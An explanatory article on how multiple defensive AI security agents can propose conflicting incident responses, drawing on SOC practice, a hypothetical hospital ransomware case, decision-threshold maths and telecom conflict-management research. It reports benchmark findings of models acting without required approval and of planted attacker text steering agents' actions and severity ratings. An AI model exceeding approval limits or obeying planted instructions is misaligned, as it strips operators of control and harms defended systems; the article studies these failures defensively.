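# When defensive AI agents disagree: conflicting responses to an incident and how to resolve them

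## What does it mean for defensive AI agents to disagree?

Defensive AI agents are programs that watch a computer network, judge whether someone is attacking it, and act against the attack through tools, such as a connection to the firewall or to the system that manages user accounts. Older security software mostly raises alarms, or quarantines a file that matches a known virus. An agent can draw up several plans, pick one and execute it step by step, which is why Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls such software "a doer, not merely a watcher".

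Organisations have begun to run several of these agents on the same network, and two agents facing the same attack can propose conflicting responses, such as disconnecting a computer and keeping it running. The operator, the person responsible for the defended system, can approve, change or stop an agent's action. But if several agents propose different actions within seconds in the middle of the night, the operator may struggle to use that power well unless someone has decided beforehand how to choose between them.

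### What defenders do during an attack

Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch their networks and respond to attacks. Sensors produce alerts all day, and analysts decide which of them point to a real intrusion. Most do not, according to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a study for which two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for about fourteen months. Analysts spend much of their shift copying values from one system into another, and a small part of it making the final judgement.

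When an alert turns out to be real, the SOC has an incident. The current US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, define an incident as something that actually or imminently endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security policy. Responders then have to investigate: which machines and accounts the attacker has touched, in what order, and how the attacker got in. Meanwhile they try to contain the attack. Containment is any action that limits its spread, and the usual ones are simple to describe:

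- isolating a computer, which cuts its network connections;
- blocking an address, so that the firewall refuses traffic to or from a machine the attacker uses;
- disabling an account, so that a stolen password no longer opens anything.

Eradication follows containment and means removing the attacker's programs and ways back in. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication, though it also limits spread. In recovery, responders return the systems to normal work, often by restoring them from a backup they have first checked for infection. Recovery can begin while the response is still going on, and the whole process often takes weeks or months.

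Nelson and colleagues state that every response strategy has trade-offs, and give the example of a team that would learn more by watching the attacker for a while but also needs to get back to normal operations. NIST's earlier guide, which the 2025 edition replaced, listed criteria for choosing a containment strategy. AWS's *Containment* summarises them as including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of services, and the time and resources a strategy takes. Any two of these criteria can conflict, and they did so when people ran the whole SOC.

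### Why there are several agents

Some organisations acquire multiple agents without planning to. Several vendors of SOC tools say they have built agents into their products, so a company that buys endpoint protection from one firm and a backup system from another may end up with an agent from each.

In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) argue for deliberately dividing the work among several specialised agents instead of giving it all to one, partly because current training methods tend to produce better agents when each has fewer actions to choose from. Smaller agents are also easier to test, and a SOC can swap one out without rebuilding the rest.

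Analysts' personal AI assistants can also differ in how they investigate. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, each analyst could rewrite the standing instructions of an AI companion, and analysts kept several versions for different investigations. Some analysts had it look up every outside address before checking the internal logs, while others had it identify the affected machine first. The companions reached the same conclusions through different steps. They could only read from the SOC's systems, and a person closed every ticket, so a bad run only wasted an investigation. Such differences would matter much more among assistants that can isolate computers.

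One documented case of the specialised kind comes from the telecoms company Orange. In CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), its security architect Willem Berroubache describes a platform that protects a regulated production environment. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes the design in more detail and identifies the environment as a 5G core, the central systems of a mobile network. A triage agent classifies suspicious events, a second agent writes new detection rules, a third proposes containment, and a fourth fetches information about the affected equipment for the others. A reviewer agent checks every proposal against written policy, and the platform then executes the action, rejects it, or escalates it by passing the decision to a human analyst.

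The platform reportedly made detection and response each about 40 per cent faster and brought more than eighty new detection rules. These figures come from the operator's own benchmark and incident metrics, compared with its previous system. CNCF describes the platform as in active development with a rollout under way, while InfoQ calls it a current production pattern.

The reviewer is an arbiter, meaning the rule, program, agent or person that decides between conflicting proposals. But the sample policy that InfoQ prints takes in only one action on one piece of equipment at a time. It checks whether the action would affect too much customer traffic, whether the proposing agent is confident enough, and whether someone could reverse the action. Two proposals could each pass these checks and still undo each other. The printed policy has no rule for such cases, though Orange may well handle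 them elsewhere in the system.

### A function with a name and no contents

The problem is older than the current generation of agents. Between 2016 and 2018, a NATO research group designed an agent to defend military computers and published the design in *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Mancini and colleagues, 2018). A reference architecture lists the parts that any such system should have, so that different builders' versions can work together. The group considered a single military vehicle with several computers on board. An enemy may be jamming the vehicle's radio, which rules out help from a distant SOC, and the crew has neither the skill nor the time to hunt for malicious software. The agent therefore has to defend the computers mostly on its own.

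The blueprint gives each agent five functions: sensing its surroundings and identifying their state, planning and selecting actions, executing them, learning from the results, and "collaboration and negotiation". In this last function, an agent exchanges information with other agents or with a command centre and tries to reach an agreed result with them. It can accept another's proposal, reject it, make its own, or update its plan.

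Kott and colleagues describe a case in which agent A finds that a service on its machine is malicious, notices that agent B's machine runs the same service, and warns B. B can shut the service down at once and rework its plans, finish what it is doing and then shut the service down, agree on condition that A takes over one of B's tasks, or ignore the warning and carry on. The case doesn't specify which option B should take, or what A may do if B ignores the warning. Kott and colleagues leave the negotiation process to future research. Five years later, Kott still listed negotiation mechanisms among the things such agents need, along with a protocol to keep an agent and a remote control centre from interfering with each other.

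Another of the 2018 scenarios shows why the gap matters. Malicious software has infected the vehicle's battle management system, which tracks friendly and enemy positions. The agents see odd traffic flowing from it to the radio system, but they leave the connection open because the battle management system is critical to the mission. The attacker uses the connection to take control of the radio, then uses the radio to send out the position data. The group invented this scenario to illustrate the design, so it isn't evidence of how often caution about a vital service backfires. But many real decisions resemble it, including the one below.

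### Four agents and one server

Suppose that at 02:00 a hospital's laboratory server starts rewriting files in bulk, and four agents respond. Ransomware behaves this way because it encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.

The endpoint agent, which protects individual computers, proposes to isolate the server. The availability agent, which keeps the hospital's services running, proposes to disable the one account being used for the rewriting and leave the server up, so that test results still reach the wards. A forensic agent proposes to copy the server's memory before anything else happens. A recovery agent proposes to restore the server from backup immediately, which would erase that memory.

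None of the four agents is malfunctioning, and each has a respectable reason for its proposal. The *Ransomware Response Checklist* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls for isolating affected systems immediately, as the endpoint agent proposes. It also calls for capturing the memory of a sample of affected machines, and TechTarget quotes CISA's warning not to destroy forensic evidence, especially evidence that disappears quickly. Magnet Forensics' *Best Practices for Ransomware and Data Extortion Memory Response* repeats the official advice that powering a machine down loses the traces of running programs held in its memory. NIST's old list of criteria included availability, and Nelson and colleagues include quick recovery among the aims they want responders to weigh.

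What the four disagree about is less obvious than it looks, because the example contains several different disagreements.

One kind of disagreement is about what is happening. The endpoint agent's proposal makes sense if the attacker controls the whole server, and the availability agent's makes sense if the attacker has only stolen one account. Both agents could be wrong, because hospitals run maintenance jobs at night and some of those rewrite a lot of files. Isolating the server because of a maintenance job would be a false containment, meaning the containment of something that was not part of an attack. More evidence can, in principle, settle this kind of disagreement. A person or an agent could check the maintenance schedule and test whether the rewritten files still open.

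Suppose the evidence now shows ransomware running under one account, with some chance that the attacker has another way in. The endpoint agent and the availability agent can agree on all of this and still disagree about what to do. Isolation protects the other computers but stops the test results. Disabling the account keeps the results coming but leaves the other computers at risk if the attacker does have another way in. The choice depends on how bad an hour without blood tests is compared with a given chance of losing ten more servers, which can't be read from a log file. Somebody at the hospital has to decide which matters more, either in advance or during the incident at 02:00.

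Agents can also agree on an action but disagree about which of them should take it. Suppose all four agree that the account must be disabled, and both the endpoint agent and the availability agent can disable it. Both may send the command, which does little harm in this case but wastes effort that another task needed. Or each may leave it to the other, and the account stays active.

Finally, the forensic agent and the recovery agent may disagree only about timing. Both can accept that the hospital needs a copy of the memory and a restored server. Copying the memory first delays the restoration, but restoring the server first erases the memory before it can be copied.

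Distinguishing these changes how the conflict can be resolved. CISA advises responders to take the first steps of its checklist in sequence, starting with isolation, and to power down only the machines they cannot disconnect. So if the forensic agent can still reach an isolated machine, the hospital could isolate the server with the power on, copy its memory, and then restore it. This plan combines three of the four proposals, and an arbiter that picked only one of them would miss it. Only the availability agent's proposal still conflicts with the others, because a server cannot be cut off from the network and serve the wards over it.

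### What practitioners propose

People who run SOCs have started to worry about this in public. Alspach (2026) interviewed three of them in August 2026 for *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be 'Very Ugly'*, an article in the trade publication CRN. James Robinson, the chief information security officer of the security company Netskope, expects every analyst to have several agents running soon, and asked what happens with "six agents responding to a security incident at the same time". He gave a modest example in which an employee reports a suspicious email and six agents all contact the analyst to offer help.

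The three interviewees each offered a remedy. Robinson suggested collision detection, an idea from early Ethernet, where computers sharing one cable could detect when another was transmitting at the same time. An agent would similarly detect that another had already claimed the incident, asked for evidence or begun a response. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, thinks SOCs mostly have what they need. Two human analysts sometimes pick up the same case, and when they do, the control plane, the system that already oversees their work, determines whose findings stand and who acts next. Khiro Mishra, the founder of the security provider Shieldient, would give each agent a job narrow enough not to overlap with any other agent's.

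These are the opinions of practitioners whose companies sell security products or services. None of them gave Alspach a count of collisions or test results for a remedy, and Robinson was describing a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet. The ideas are still reasonable, and the hospital case gives some sense of how much each would help.

Collision detection addresses who responds to an incident. It would spare the analyst five of the six messages and stop two agents from disabling the same account twice. It helps much less with the laboratory server, where the four agents are attempting four different things. If the recovery agent claims the incident first, the others don't act and the memory is lost. Sidhu's control plane does more because it can break ties over findings as well as actions, but it needs a rule for breaking them, and "who gets primacy" is what is in dispute. A human SOC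 can leave part of that rule unwritten because two analysts can talk to each other.

Mishra's advice has a different problem. The hospital's agents already have very narrow roles, but they still conflict because their separate jobs involve the same machine. Narrow roles may even make the conflict worse, because an agent built only to preserve evidence has no reason to consider how its actions affect the wards.

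## Why do agents facing the same incident recommend different actions?

Narrow roles explain only part of the conflict at the hospital. Two agents with the same role can also recommend different actions, as can a single agent run twice on the same alert.

### Different evidence, and different readings of it

Agents often start from the same alert but examine different evidence. The hospital's endpoint agent reads the laboratory server's own activity records, while the availability agent watches the traffic between the server and the wards. Suppose only the availability agent can open the maintenance schedule, which lists a job for 02:00. The availability agent then has a good reason to think the rewriting is harmless, but the endpoint agent never sees the schedule.

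*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) measured how much the search for evidence matters. The language model GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 security alerts from four days of recorded activity, including 225 from an attack. It had the same logs and tools every time but used five different approaches. In one it made a few searches in a single pass, and in another each result guided the next search. All five approaches caught the same 32 attack alerts and missed the same 26. On the other 167, at least one approach escalated the alert to a person and at least one dismissed it.

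Much of this split came from what the searches returned. The step-by-step approach dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30.3 per cent when at least one search found a record. On the 120 attack alerts where both approaches found records, the step-by-step approach escalated 79 and the single-pass approach escalated 85. An empty search is weak evidence that there was no attack, since the agent may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, yet the model often treated it as a reason to close the alert. Each approach ran only once per alert, so chance may explain some of the split. Nearly all the attack alerts came from someone probing a web server, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

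Agents can interpret the same evidence differently. Encrypted and compressed files are hard to tell apart with a simple test, so one hospital agent could blame ransomware for the rewritten files and another could blame a job that compresses old records. Human experts can also disagree, as happened when Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built the *SIR-Bench* test incidents at Amazon Web Services. One security engineer labelled each case as an attack or a false alarm and a second reviewed the label, and they disagreed on about 8 per cent of cases. A reviewer normally sees the first label, so independent labelling might have produced more disagreement.

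Language models can also respond differently to the same instructions. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the files of 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC and asked each for a response plan. The policy required approval before anyone isolated or restored a computer. When the prompt left it out, 54 per cent of GPT-5.2's plans and 36 per cent of Claude's included one of these actions without approval. Adding the policy lowered GPT-5.2's share to 47 per cent and raised Claude's to 87 per cent. So even with the same policy in their prompts, the two models must have differed on at least 80 of the 200 incidents about whether to include one of these actions without approval.

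The analysts who had handled these incidents chose differently from both models. In 515 of the 800 plans, the models left out a reset of administrator passwords that the analysts had carried out. The models also proposed restoring the computer in 431 plans, but no restore appears in the analysts' records. That difference may partly reflect record-keeping, because the records covered only three of the five actions open to the models.

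### Different goals and thresholds

The hospital deliberately gave its agents different goals. An agent's goal affects its decisions by changing how heavily the agent weighs each kind of mistake. A short calculation for a single action shows how.

Let p be the probability that the laboratory server is under attack. If there is no attack, isolating the server is a needless containment, which costs F. If there is an attack, leaving the server connected costs M, which is the extra loss compared with isolating it. The expected cost of isolating is then (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of leaving the server connected is pM. Isolating is cheaper when

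(1 − p)F < pM,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose both agents have seen the same evidence and put the probability of an attack at 0.3. The endpoint agent treats a missed attack as far worse than needless isolation, with F = 10 and M = 190. Its threshold is 10/200, or 0.05, so it isolates the server. The availability agent counts a needless loss of blood tests as heavily as a missed attack, with F = 100 and M = 100. Its threshold is 100/200, or 0.5, so it leaves the server connected.

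Each agent has chosen correctly by its own costs. The endpoint agent expects to lose 7 by isolating and 57 by waiting, while the availability agent expects to lose 70 by isolating and 30 by waiting. They will conflict whenever the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.5, a range that covers many incidents in their first minutes. (An agent with several possible actions has to compare the expected cost of each one.)

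Many agents built on language models have no explicit F or M, but their choices still imply a ratio between the two. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, estimated this ratio for six models in emergency medicine. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. They then calculated the ratio from the probability threshold that best matched the two sets of answers.

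These costs varied considerably between models, and between reasoning levels of the same model. The models compared most closely were all good at ranking patients by urgency, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. So much of the difference between models lay in how much risk each accepted before acting. The patients were written case descriptions, but a SOC could use the same method on its own agents.

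Including the penalties for errors in an agent's instructions helps, but not reliably. When Yamin and colleagues told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, the more capable ones adjusted their thresholds in the right direction. The Claude models adjusted less than the instruction required, and some small models without reasoning barely adjusted. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models without special training make mistakes even when there is only one action to consider and both penalties are known. Some misapply the penalties, and others state one probability when asked for it and a different one when they have to decide.

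The probabilities can also be misleading. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not match how often the events happened. Two agents that both report a 30 per cent probability may therefore agree less than they appear to.

### How soon four models acted in OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an incident to test whether models with real containment tools use them at the right time. The attack starts with a phishing email. The attacker then uses a stolen password, moves to another computer, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker but has to follow this order.

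The defending model has fifteen steps. At each one it can search the logs, open an email or an alert, isolate a computer, block a web domain, reset a user's account, or submit its report and finish. The attack continues while the model investigates.

For containment, Barnes scores only what the model does, not what it writes about its actions. The model earns 1 point for a correct containment and loses 0.5 for a false one, up to a limit for each type of action. It also earns 1 point for each detail of the attack it identifies correctly and loses 0.5 for each one it leaves unknown. It loses 2 points for acting on text that the attacker planted and 0.1 for every step.

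Ignoring the penalty per step, the containment points amount to F = 0.5 and M = 1, which gives a threshold of one in three. Once a model reaches the penalty limit for a type of false containment, further ones of that type don't lower its score. A model can therefore score highly by containing almost everything, and Barnes warns against using the total score to decide whether an agent is ready for deployment.

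Each model played 40 episodes. Barnes gives these results in a later post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026):

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with at least one false containment | Average step of first containment | False containments per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
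| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 0.44 |

In one scenario that Barnes plots step by step, GPT-5.2 began containment at step 4, while the attacker was still using the stolen password. Sonnet 4.5 kept investigating until step 11, after the attacker had reached the data. If both models had been defending the same company, they would have disagreed for seven steps about whether to begin containment.

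Sonnet 4.5 had a lower false-containment rate than GPT-5.2, mostly because it often took no action. It contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and in all 15 the attacker tried to send the data out. Of the 25 episodes in which it did act, 18 (72 per cent) included a false containment, compared with 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. The two models made almost the same number of false containments for each correct one.

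OpenSec records actions but no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a model that needs less certainty before acting from one that becomes certain sooner. Barnes also ran the models separately, so we can only infer their disagreement by comparing the runs. The test does not show how two of them would behave together.

These figures call for caution because they differ so much from those in an earlier version. A preprint of 30 January 2026 reported false containments in 97 per cent of GPT-5.2's episodes and 72 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in both versions. The preprint lists 40 scenarios, all at the standard difficulty. The later post lists 60, only 20 of them standard, yet still describes 40 standard episodes per model, so some scenarios may have run twice. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) adds that Sonnet 4.5 ran without extended reasoning,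 and it might behave differently in a product that turns reasoning on.

Newer models have replaced all four. Barnes's later results include two of the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both contained something in every episode, and they made at least one false containment in 92.5 and 97.5 per cent of episodes respectively. Sonnet 4.6 looked up trusted evidence about its target before 72.2 per cent of its containments, compared with 39.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, but it made false containments in twice as many episodes. If a hospital upgraded the model behind one agent, its agents could stop agreeing about when to act.

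A later benchmark, *SecRespond* (2026), tests investigation and repair with 280 checkpoints across ten compromised cloud computers. Each scenario is a snapshot taken after the break-in, so it offers little information about how long a model waits while an attack spreads.

### Different moments, and chance

Two agents can recommend different actions because they read the same record a few minutes apart and it changed in between. Suppose the endpoint agent reads the account list at 02:01, and the availability agent disables the suspicious account at 02:02. At 02:03, the endpoint agent proposes isolating the server because it still counts the account as active. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes software that detects such errors, in which an agent relies on a value that another agent has since changed. Randomness in agents' choices makes it harder to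 tell whether the outdated value caused the recommendation, because the agent might have made the same one after reading the new value.

Chance alone also produces disagreements. A language model picks each word partly at random from the likely options, so the same agent could propose disabling the account on one run and isolating the server on the next. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to make the model favour the most likely word. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can return different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero.

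Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the models scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order. They scored 0.69 for giving those tools the same details, and that score fell to 0.52 when the task was vague. These differences did little harm, since many were different ways of phrasing a search. In containment, however, one of those details is the name of the computer to isolate. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, which makes output more random than OpenSec's setting of 0.2.

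Security agents can appear more consistent than this. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times, and its results varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) also reports fairly low variation on most incident-analysis tasks.

An agent's average accuracy can stay stable even when many of its verdicts change between runs. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines scanners that use a language model to check add-on packages for malicious content. Over three identical runs, one scanner changed its verdict on 42.2 per cent of the packages in one collection, while its overall accuracy score barely moved. The steadiest scanner changed between 1.2 and 16.3 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the collection. Scanning packages is a different job from responding to an incident, but a SOC that relies on an agent's average accuracy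 could overlook similar inconsistency.

### Evidence planted by the attacker

Defensive agents have to read material that attackers can write, including emails, file names and parts of log entries. Someone attacking the hospital could use such material to try to make the encryption look like maintenance, or to make a healthy server look infected so that the hospital's own agent disconnects it.

OpenSec includes planted instructions at three levels of complexity, and Barnes counts an instruction as successful if the model uses a planted name or address in an action. The simplest instructions succeeded in at most 7.5 per cent of episodes. At the middle level, the rate was 25 per cent for GPT-5.2, 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, and 15 per cent for both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. The rates were higher for the newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, at 45 and 42.5 per cent. The most complex instructions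 never succeeded against Sonnet 4.5, and their highest success rate was 15 per cent, against Opus 4.6.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested whether planted evidence changes how serious an agent thinks an alert is. Four models each rated 64 alerts that included such evidence, and got between 26.6 and 56.3 per cent of them wrong. Some of those errors would have happened without the planted evidence, so the study also compared each alert with a clean copy. In 18.8 to 25 per cent of cases, the models rated the clean copy correctly and the altered one wrongly. The models were therefore about equally vulnerable to planted evidence, though not necessarily on the same alerts.

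If planted evidence misleads only one of two agents, their disagreement looks ordinary to the operator, but if it misleads both, they agree and the operator gets no warning.

### Which disagreements better information can settle

More evidence can end the conflict between the endpoint agent and the availability agent if it moves the probability below 0.05 or above 0.5, even if neither agent changes how it weighs the harm of a wrong decision. Both agents start at 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose they check the maintenance schedule together.

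If the schedule shows no job for 02:00, and this is five times as likely during an attack as during harmless rewriting, the odds of an attack rise to 15 to 7, a probability of 0.68, and both agents isolate the server. If the schedule does list a job, and this is ten times as likely when the rewriting is harmless, the odds fall to 3 to 70, a probability of 0.04, and both leave the server connected. A clue only twice as likely during an attack would raise the probability to 0.46, and the agents would still disagree.

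Sharing evidence also helps agents that have searched different systems or read the same one at different times, provided that each reading has a timestamp. If they disagree about what the rewritten files mean, one of them can try to open a few. However, ransomware keeps encrypting files while the agents do this. Yagubyan's results on vague tasks suggest that clearer evidence would also reduce the effect of chance, but it won't eliminate it.

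Extra information does not help if the attacker wrote it. An email, a log entry and a support ticket that repeat the same planted claim are no better than a single source, and a compromised agent can pass the claim to other agents or vote according to it. The maintenance schedule is useful here only if the attacker cannot edit it.

Agents with different goals can disagree even when the facts are certain. Suppose everyone at the hospital knows that ransomware is running on the server. The availability agent may still rate an hour without blood tests as worse than losing the computers that isolation would save. M is then negative, and that agent won't isolate the server however high the probability of ransomware is.

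The hospital could give both agents the same F and M, and Yamin and colleagues recommend stating such priorities openly. They also note that a crowded emergency department and a remote clinic could reasonably choose different values. Even within one hospital, the right values can change quickly, because losing the laboratory for an hour matters much more when a patient is bleeding in surgery.

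## What happens when conflicting actions are carried out, and can the conflict be caught first?

If nobody settles a disagreement in time, both agents may act. Some of the most careful measurements of the effects come from mobile phone networks, where engineers have worked on the problem for more than a decade.

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects to phones by radio. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), a phone company can buy control programs, called xApps, from different vendors and run them on one controller, which adjusts the network in cycles lasting from ten milliseconds to one second. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites controllers designed for potentially hundreds of xApps. One might save energy while another tries to prevent dropped calls. Like the hospital's agents, xApps can come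 from different builders, pursue different goals and change the same system, though they don't defend anything and many are much simpler than an agent built on a language model.

### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict between control programs.

In a direct conflict, two programs try to set the same thing to different values. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives the example of one program assigning a phone to one cell and a second program immediately assigning it to another. Only the second command lasts, and the first program may misjudge what its own command achieved. At the hospital, the endpoint agent could disconnect the laboratory server and the availability agent could then reconnect it. The endpoint agent might treat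 the attack as contained while the server is back on the network.

In an indirect conflict, two programs change different things that affect the same part of the system. For example, one program tilts an antenna and another changes a numerical offset that influences which cell a phone prefers. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells, so the boundary can swing back and forth as each program reacts to the other. In the hospital, the availability agent could open a firewall route from a standby server to the wards while the endpoint agent disables the account the standby logs in with. The wards would then get no test results, even though neither agent changed the other's setting.

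An implicit conflict arises when programs with different goals harm each other's results in ways not visible from their actions. For example, a program that maximises service quality for one group of users may interfere with one that minimises switches between cells. At the hospital, the forensic agent might turn on detailed logging everywhere to preserve evidence. The logs would fill the storage that the nightly backups need, and the recovery agent would discover two days later that the latest backups are incomplete.

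Researchers have used these terms inconsistently. In *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) tried to define them precisely using sets. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of settings that two programs can change, and for each performance measure k, let G(k) be the set of settings known to influence it.

- A direct conflict can occur if I₁ and I₂ have a setting in common.
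- An indirect conflict can occur if G(k) contains settings that belong to different programs.
- An implicit conflict occurs if k changes in response to a setting outside G(k).

Once engineers discover the unexpected link, they add the setting to G(k), and the same conflict then counts as indirect. On this definition, a conflict is implicit because people don't yet know about the link in their own network that causes it. The hospital could reclassify the logging problem as indirect just by recording that backups and logs share storage.

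### How a framework detects and resolves them

Adamczyk and Kliks designed a framework that intercepts every command from the control programs before it reaches the network. The framework records when each command arrived, which program sent it, its target, the settings it changes, and the program's estimate of how long it will stay in force.

The framework finds direct conflicts by comparing each new command with all the commands still in force. It reports a conflict if two commands have the same target and change at least one of the same settings. It ignores the values they give those settings, so it would also flag two hospital agents that both disable the same account. That could be useful because it would catch a duplicate commitment, in which two agents take on the same task and another task may go undone.

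Detecting indirect conflicts requires a map that groups the settings affecting the same part of the network. The phone company can write this map by hand, take it from a standard, or let the framework learn it during operation. For each new command, the framework looks up the group it belongs to and searches for other recent commands in that group. A hospital would need a similar list of everything the test results depend on, including the server, its accounts, the firewall routes and the standby. The check would miss conflicts involving any dependency left off the list.

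The framework can detect implicit conflicts only after they have done some damage. When a monitor detects a drop in the network's performance, the framework looks for recent commands that might explain it. If it finds a correlation, it adds one to a counter for those commands, and it reports a conflict once the counter passes a threshold. This is reasonable for a phone network, which makes similar adjustments all day, but much less useful against ransomware, because the hospital can't go through the same attack enough times to reach the threshold.

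When the framework detects a conflict, a second component decides whether to let each command through, change it or block it. Adamczyk and Kliks did not specify which rule it should use to decide. In their test they used the simplest one, which favours a program chosen in advance.

### What the tests found

The test simulated 19 base stations and 380 moving users for 1,000 seconds. One program was meant to prevent dropped connections and needless switching between cells, and the other was meant to spread the load evenly. The two conflicted indirectly over where phones should switch.

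When the framework favoured the first program, the number of switches between cells fell by over 7 per cent, but the network refused more calls because busy stations could not shed their load. When it favoured the load balancer, refused calls fell by over 7 per cent, but dropped connections and switches both rose. Adamczyk and Kliks preferred favouring the first program because the side effects were smaller, but a company that mostly cares about refused calls could reasonably favour the load balancer.

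The first test with real radio transmission came two years later. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used one base station, three Samsung phones and two control programs in a laboratory near Washington, DC. Every ten seconds, both programs recalculated how to divide the station's capacity between a priority group of phones and an ordinary group. One always split the capacity evenly. The other gave the priority group a share equal to the average of one half and the proportion of phones in that group.

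With one phone in each group, both programs arrive at 50 per cent, so they don't conflict. When a third phone joins the priority group, that group has two thirds of the phones. The second program now gives it (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or about 58 per cent, while the first still gives it 50. The programs begin to overwrite each other, although nobody has changed either of them. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) makes the more general point that two programs may conflict under some conditions and coexist under others. Passing one joint test on a quiet day is therefore weak evidence that two agents are compatible.

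The programs differed by only 8 percentage points, but the effect on users was large. In the most unstable run, one phone's download speed swung between roughly 10 and 24 megabits per second. Sultana and colleagues ran the test ten times without the framework and ten times with it set to block the even-split program whenever the two conflicted. The framework cut the average standard deviation of download speed by 78 per cent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed rose only from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, which is less than the variation between runs of the same type.

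This is good evidence that unresolved direct conflict can make a system unstable, and that a simple rule can stop it. It is weaker evidence for the rule itself, because blocking one of two programs whenever they disagree is close to switching that program off, and Sultana and colleagues did not compare the framework with switching it off. The test also included no indirect or implicit conflicts.

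In some cases, a compromise between conflicting commands may work better than choosing one of them. In a 2024 simulation by Wadud and colleagues, an energy-saving program set a transmitter to 3 dBm, about two thousandths of a watt, and a second program then set it to 50 dBm, which is 100 watts. They compared five responses over 500 repetitions: letting the latest command stand, resetting the power to its default, favouring the first program, favouring the second, and calculating a compromise that tried to meet both programs' minimum requirements. The compromise gave the best energy efficiency and the fewest lost connections, about 17 per cent fewer than letting the latest command stand. Resetting to the default caused the most lost connections. It could also be a poor choice for a SOC during an attack, because the original setting may be the one that let the attacker in.

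These results come from one direct conflict in a simulated network of four base stations. Compromise is also easier with transmitter power, because it can take any value in a range, than with a server that is either isolated or not. The hospital may still have options in between, such as blocking all of the server's traffic except the test results going to the wards.

### Why implicit conflicts are the hardest to detect

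A direct conflict can be detected from the commands alone, but detecting an indirect one also takes a map of how the affected systems are connected. An implicit conflict is harder to detect because each command looks harmless and the map shows no connection between them. The damage appears after many other commands have run, so even someone who notices it may not be able to tell which command caused it.

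Reported accuracy figures can overstate how easy detection is. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz's rule-based detector classified every conflict correctly in about half a millisecond, but they tested it on five invented programs whose connections they had specified themselves. The detector also labels a conflict implicit whenever it fits neither of the other two definitions, and it runs only after a performance measure has fallen below its limit.

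Newer methods are designed to learn the hidden connections from data. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes GRAPHICA, a model that predicts all three kinds of conflict and identifies the program causing them, even when some kinds are rare in the data. Such models need examples, but Wadud and colleagues' 2026 survey of 106 papers found a shortage of labelled conflict data and of complete tests on implicit conflicts. It also found that researchers have neglected to check whether resolutions worked.

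Tracing a failure to its cause is harder for defenders because the attacker is changing the system too. If the hospital's backups fail at 03:00, the cause could be the forensic agent's logs or the ransomware, and correlating the failure with the agents' recent commands won't show which. The agents could even mistake the side effects of their own actions for a new attack and respond to them.

### When two alarms really disagree

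Aviation engineers studied a related problem, conflicts between automatic alerting systems, before open radio networks existed. Aircraft carry several of these systems, often from different manufacturers, and two of them can give the crew different messages about the same danger. Some aviation rules rank alerts in a fixed order, but a designer first needs to know which differing messages conflict.

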